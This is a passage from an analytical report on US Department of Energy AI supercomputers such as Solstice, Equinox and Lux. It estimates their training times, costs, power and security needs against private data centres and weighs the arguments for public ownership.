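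The plan for Solstice seems to have changed as well. Verdict reported in 2025 that Solstice and Equinox together would reach 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". The May 2026 summary gives Solstice alone 5,000 exaflops and replaces its Blackwell GPUs with Vera Rubin ones. A machine-written summary is weak evidence, but simple division supports it:

| Announcement | Total (exaflops) | GPUs | Petaflops per GPU |
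|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, both machines | 2,200 | 110,000 Blackwell | 20 |
| May 2026, Solstice only | 5,000 | 100,000 Vera Rubin | 50 |

These are about the speeds that Nvidia advertises for one Blackwell and one Vera Rubin GPU in FP4. The higher total therefore comes from a newer chip, with no increase in the number of GPUs, and both totals are in a format used mainly for running finished models. The summary's claim that Solstice would be five times as fast as the whole TOP500 list compares speeds in different number formats. It implies that the list adds up to 1,000 exaflops. In FP64 the total must be below 140 exaflops, since the fastest machine reaches 2.2 and every machine after Lux, in fourteenth place, is slower than 0.221.

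A change of chip would make Solstice a better machine but would probably delay it. Los Alamos was expecting only its first Vera Rubin test server in the summer of 2026, so Argonne was very unlikely to have 100,000 of the GPUs running by the end of that year. The change also suggests that the 2025 announcement described an intention more than a firm order.

DOE, Argonne and the companies call the arrangement a public-private partnership, but they have not said publicly who will pay for the machines, who will own them or how they will divide the computing time. Argonne says the systems will serve scientific research for the Genesis Mission, which would be true whether DOE had all of the time or a tenth of it. Outsiders can work out how many servers DOE's share of Lux represents, but they cannot do the same for Solstice, which is far more important to the bid for frontier AI.

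Some of the computing in the deal required no construction. DOE's announcement included immediate access to Nvidia Hopper and newer Blackwell GPUs provided by Oracle. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* also announced three smaller systems, which the laboratory was buying through an existing partnership. By late 2026, Argonne's researchers may well have had more use from these smaller systems than from the two larger machines.

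### Data centres on DOE land

Argonne announced Solstice and Equinox as a response to a July 2025 executive order on data centre permits. The order also directed DOE and other departments to make federal land available for data centres. In April 2025, DOE had already listed 16 sites on its land that might suit private AI data centres. In July it chose four to offer first: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah in Kentucky. It aimed to have data centres operating by the end of 2027.

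DOE's sites are attractive because many already have high-capacity power connections, and some have room for new power stations, including nuclear ones. The terms DOE set out when it sought proposals amount to pure hosting. The developer leases the land, pays for everything on it, including the power, and takes the risk that its GPUs will become outdated.

All of the four sites except Paducah adjoin a national laboratory. A lease could reserve some GPU time for the neighbouring laboratory's scientists, or let DOE take rent as computing time. Without such a clause, a laboratory would gain little from having a data centre next door rather than in another state, apart from a shorter network connection. The user-facility rules on merit review and open access would not normally apply, because they govern facilities that DOE runs for researchers, not those run by its tenants.

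### How company models reach the laboratories

A laboratory can use a leading AI model without training one, and running a model takes far fewer GPUs than training it. The laboratory can install a copy on its own computer or send questions to a copy in a company's data centre. Installing a copy requires the model's weights, which companies guard closely because anyone who copies them has the model.

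OpenAI agreed to the first arrangement with Los Alamos in January 2025. With help from Microsoft, it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer built with Nvidia processors, for researchers from all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. A computer on such a network cannot send questions to a company's public cloud, so the laboratory has to hold a working copy of the model's weights. OpenAI still owns the model, and Los Alamos cannot publish the copy or pass it on. But the laboratory controls the machine and the data, and OpenAI cannot switch the model off remotely. The disadvantage is that the model does not improve until somebody installs a new version.

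Anthropic, by contrast, kept control of the weights when Livermore made Claude available to its staff of about 10,000 in July 2025. Livermore used the company's enterprise service, which ran the model on cloud servers off site. In December 2025 Google similarly offered all 17 laboratories early access to its "AI co-scientist", a system that proposes and criticises research hypotheses. It runs on Google's cloud, so Google holds the weights.

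OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the 24 organisations that signed agreements with DOE in December 2025. The agreements set out areas for cooperation but did not oblige the companies to hand over any weights. For most research, a cloud service is probably the better option, since the laboratory gets new versions promptly and needs no GPUs of its own. It does not suit classified work unless the company has a cloud that the government has approved for such work. The company also decides when to retire a version, which is awkward for a scientist who needs to repeat an experiment on the same model two years later.

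Argonne can avoid that problem. Its inference service gives researchers cloud-like access to language models and scientific models that run on the laboratory's own computers. The language models are open-weight, meaning their developers let anyone download them. Argonne can keep an old version for as long as it likes, adapt it to a particular science and examine its weights without asking the developer. It can do none of this with a model that a company offers only through its own cloud, however many GPUs the laboratory has.

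## Judging whether a laboratory could own a frontier-scale cluster

Announcements of new machines usually give the number of GPUs and the speed in exaflops. A reader can use these to estimate how long the machine would take to train a leading model, and so whether it is frontier-scale. The laboratory's money, power, staff and security have to be checked separately.

### Decoding the headline number

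The first step is to divide the cluster's speed by its number of GPUs. For Solstice and Equinox as first announced, with 2,200 exaflops in total, this gave 20 petaflops per GPU, about the speed Nvidia advertises in FP4.

A private data centre shows how much of that speed a training run could use. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), SpaceXAI's Memphis site had about 440,000 Blackwell GPUs in June 2026 and could perform 2,200 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, or 5 petaflops per GPU. That total happens to match Argonne's, but SpaceXAI needed four times as many GPUs to reach it.

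The difference comes from two doublings. A Blackwell GPU works twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8. Nvidia's highest figure also assumes sparsity, which doubles the speed again by setting half the numbers in a model to zero in a fixed pattern, so that the chip can skip them. Developers seldom train large models that way. For training in FP8, Solstice as first announced would have a peak of about 500 exaflops and Equinox about 50. Lux's 20 exaflops is already an FP8 figure.

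### Estimating the training time

The rest is one division:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of GPUs × speed per GPU × share of peak achieved)

The last term is needed because GPUs spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from each other. A share of 35% is a reasonable assumption for a large cluster. At 50%, the run times below would all be 30% shorter.

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On Lux it would take more than two years:

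5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (20 × 10¹⁸ × 0.35) ≈ 71 million seconds ≈ 2.3 years

Solstice would need 33 days. Starting a run of 2.3 years would not be sensible, because a developer who started later could overtake it with better algorithms, cheaper chips and a larger budget. Epoch AI has modelled how long a run can usefully last given these improvements.

However, Grok 4 may be a poor yardstick for late 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of training runs on the forum LessWrong, thinks the largest Claude models are exceptions. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Claude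 Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a bigger model in 2027.

| Training run | Operations | Lux | Equinox | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 1 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 months | 66 days | 7 days |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 16 months | 6.5 months | 20 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 years | 11 months | 33 days |
| A larger model of 2027 (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 6.8 years | 2.7 years | 99 days |

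All the times assume FP8 and use of the whole machine. Nesov's two guesses are for a 16-bit format, in which these GPUs run about half as fast, so a developer using that format would need twice as long, or 40 days on Solstice for Fable 5.0 and six and a half months for the 2027 model. The guesses are also unstable. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026) gave a figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Mythos 5, a model of the same class as Fable 5, which is about four times the one he uses now.

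Even so, Solstice passes the test for every model companies have released, and probably for next year's models. Equinox passes for the smaller released models. Lux, with about 4,000 GPUs, would come surprisingly close for its size, but only if Genesis researchers and paying users all gave up their time on it for more than five months.

If Argonne gets Vera Rubin GPUs instead of Blackwell ones, Solstice will have more spare capacity. Nesov's figures for the chip imply about 17.5 petaflops per GPU in FP8, assuming FP8 again runs at half the speed of FP4. The 2027 model would then take about four weeks to train.

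### What the calculation leaves out

A laboratory with only enough GPUs for the final training run would have to guess which training recipe to use. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that the big companies put "a lot of total compute" into experiments to find out which recipes work best. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, considers such experiments essential before a long and costly run.

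Grok 4's results suggest that more training data alone does not guarantee a much better model. Its developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspect that it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. McCandlish likewise attributes much of the recent progress to algorithms. A cluster within DOE's reach may therefore be large enough to train a very good model, but companies keep the necessary methods secret. DOE would have to rediscover them, license them or hire people who know them, and the training-time formula does not account for any of these steps.

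### Against the largest private clusters

Epoch AI estimates the size of private data centres from satellite images, permits and company documents. It measures their computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia GPU released in 2022. One Blackwell GPU counts as about two and a half H100s.

| Site | H100 equivalents | Power for computing equipment (megawatts) | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
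| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | About $47 billion |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 | $31.2 billion |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 | $39.3 billion |
| Solstice as first announced | About 250,000 | About 220 | About $8.3 billion |

The sizes of the private sites come from Epoch AI's late November ranking, and the costs of Abilene and New Carlisle come from its *AI data centers updates*. The cost of Colossus 2 is the June estimate, scaled up in proportion to the site's power. Solstice's power and cost are estimated by scaling down those of SpaceXAI's first 110,000 Blackwell GPUs to 100,000. Lux would equal about 10,000 H100s, less than 1% of Colossus 2's capacity.

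These figures are approximate. Epoch AI expects about 80% of the power estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also cautions that a site's computers may not all work on the same training run. SpaceXAI, for example, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. The gap between Solstice and the computers that a company devotes to one model is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

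Timing is a bigger problem for DOE than size. SpaceXAI started clearing land in Memphis in February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it had its first 110,000 Blackwell GPUs online there by 19 October, nine days before DOE announced the same number for Argonne. SpaceXAI has since added several times as many. Argonne's Solstice would be among the world's most powerful AI systems "likely for years to come", according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*, but it has not opened.

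Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a machine that matched the record when DOE ordered it would have about a quarter of the record computing power after 13 months, the time Lux took. After three years, a typical wait for an ordinary purchase, it would have about one thirty-fifth. Microsoft plans to complete a 2,263-megawatt site in Wisconsin in 2028, the year HPE is due to deliver Discovery.

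The laboratories had fallen behind well before Genesis. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months and their hardware cost every year, and that private industry had outpaced government and academia. According to Epoch AI, the five large cloud and internet companies that now own 71% of the world's AI computing already owned 63% in early 2024.

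### The price of ownership

Solstice would cost about $8.3 billion, as much as 14 El Capitans. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which implies almost the same total. The bill behind FASST would have authorised $2.4 billion a year, enough for DOE to pay for Solstice in three and a half years if it spent the money on nothing else. At the $467.8 million in the Senate's draft for 2027, paying for it would take nearly 18 years.

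Companies spend much more. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). This is more than 370 times FASST's yearly amount, but the commitments run over several years, so current spending is a fairer comparison. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. At that rate, it would spend FASST's annual budget in about three weeks.

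A laboratory doesn't have to match this spending, since it doesn't serve millions of customers, but it would have to keep spending. About two thirds of the typical cost goes on computing hardware, which ages quickly, and a third on the building, power equipment and other items. A federal agency starts preparing its budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins, and the record for a single site grows about sixfold in that time. A frontier-scale cluster could therefore fall behind the frontier before DOE finished paying for it. DOE could reduce this risk by building the site and its power supply once and asking Congress to fund new processors every two or three years, but Congress would have to agree each time.

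### Power, chips, staff and security

Solstice's computing equipment would draw about six times El Capitan's peak, and cooling would add perhaps 20% to 40%, for a total of 260 to 300 megawatts. Argonne, where it would be built, has no computer that now draws more than about 39. Private developers also struggle to get enough power, but they have more options. SpaceXAI put gas turbines for its Memphis site across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Private projects can still fail to get power on time. Oracle, DOE's partner for Solstice, invoked force majeure against the developer of a New Mexico data centre over energy delays (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). Idaho or Savannah River might suit a cluster of this size better than Argonne, which is in the suburbs of Chicago.

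A laboratory that found the money and the power would still have to wait for chips. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin systems but did not address rumours of a delay to the next generation's rack. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the delay to problems with a circuit board inside the rack. Such a delay affects every buyer, but a company can switch to a different chip within weeks, while a laboratory may have to reopen a contract that took a year to negotiate.

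The total cost of researchers' pay is a relatively small obstacle. One commenter on Nesov's post puts the pay of Anthropic's researchers at $350,000 to $800,000 a year. At the top of that range, a team of 100 would cost $80 million a year, or about 1% of the price of Solstice. The laboratories' private operators are not bound by the federal pay scale, but DOE reimburses the salaries and would have to defend paying an AI researcher far more than a physicist at the same laboratory.

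Security may require more change than any of these. Lux and Frontier both run under what DOE calls Moderate controls, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. These are strict enough for export-controlled software and data, and Oak Ridge plans a stronger version that would also cover certain military technology and patients' health records. The weights of a leading model would be a much more attractive target. DOE knows how to protect such things, since its weapons laboratories keep nuclear designs on classified networks. But a classified machine would exclude most of the scientists Genesis is supposed to help, along with many of the people best able to train the model.

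### The arguments over ownership

DOE made the fullest case for public capacity in FASST, which promised models for national security, scientific discoveries and a contribution to AI governance. Lockwood, who is sceptical about much of the programme, calls governance "the most compelling aspect". A government that trains its own models learns how they work and what they can do without relying on what companies disclose. But studying a model takes far fewer GPUs than training one, and Los Alamos already has an OpenAI model on its own computer. Governance is therefore a good reason for DOE to have access to weights and a medium-sized machine, but a weaker reason to spend $8 billion.

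The answer is similar for classified work. A weapons laboratory needs its own computer, but it can adapt an existing model to its data instead of training a new one.

Open science is a better argument for training. Companies rarely publish their best models' weights or their methods, and a laboratory could publish both. NVIDIA says that scientists will use Solstice and Equinox to train "new frontier models" for open science. But a model as good as the best would also be useful to hostile governments and criminals, and DOE could not recall the weights after releasing them. For the models that justified the largest machine, DOE would probably have to choose between publishing them and controlling who uses them. Models for a single science, such as chemistry or climate, would raise this problem less often, and most would need fewer GPUs.

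Supporters of public ownership also want independence from vendors. PYMNTS's *White House Unveils 'Genesis Mission' to Harness Federally-Funded Scientific Data for AI* (2025) argues that the list of Genesis collaborators makes today's cloud companies and chipmakers "gatekeepers of federally-backed scientific compute". If DOE bought its own machine, it could decide who used it and which models ran on it, and no cloud company could raise the price or withdraw the service. But DOE would still depend on Nvidia or AMD for the processors, as Los Alamos does for Mission and Vision.

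Some people want the government to own a leading cluster so that a powerful technology doesn't belong only to a few companies. Others fear concentrating that power in the government. The department that would own the cluster also builds nuclear weapons, and the President can fire its Secretary at will. PYMNTS cites TechPolicy's concern about how safeguards will develop under an administration that has withdrawn earlier AI safety orders. Merit review by outside scientists, which already governs Frontier and Aurora, would limit the danger, but a President could exempt a new machine from it. McCandlish's figures weaken both arguments. The LessWrong user backslashN worries that if leading models need so little computing, governments can no longer control AI by monitoring large clusters. By the same reasoning, owning one would give a government only modest power over everyone else's AI.

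The more immediate objection is that the money would come from basic research. Gil denies that Genesis is diverting research funds, but Solstice would cost about nine times the $890 million that the administration proposed to cut from the Office of Science. If Congress paid for such a machine without increasing DOE's science budget, other research would almost certainly suffer.

Sharing is attractive mainly because it avoids this choice. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the Argonne partnership a "common sense approach" and said that it would bring computers online faster than ever, which has so far not happened with Equinox. Argonne's director, Paul Kearns, emphasised that the new machines would connect directly to experiments such as the Advanced Photon Source, the laboratory's X-ray facility. That is a reason to have a computer on site, whoever owns it, rather than rent one. Renting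 will also become easier, since Amazon plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for government customers.

Lockwood objected to sharing because the purpose of Solstice was as unclear as its financing. NVIDIA's announcement mentions "industry investments and use cases", so companies apparently expect to use part of the machine, but the size of their share is still undisclosed.

DOE should ask for a contract that lets it reserve half of Solstice for three months at a time. This would give it most of what it wants from a frontier-scale cluster without the cost of owning one. By the training-time formula, a laboratory with sole use of half of Solstice's Blackwell GPUs could train a model of Fable 5.0's estimated size in about 80 days, even in the slower 16-bit format. The same GPU-hours, split into small allocations over a year, would support hundreds of useful projects but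 could not train that model.
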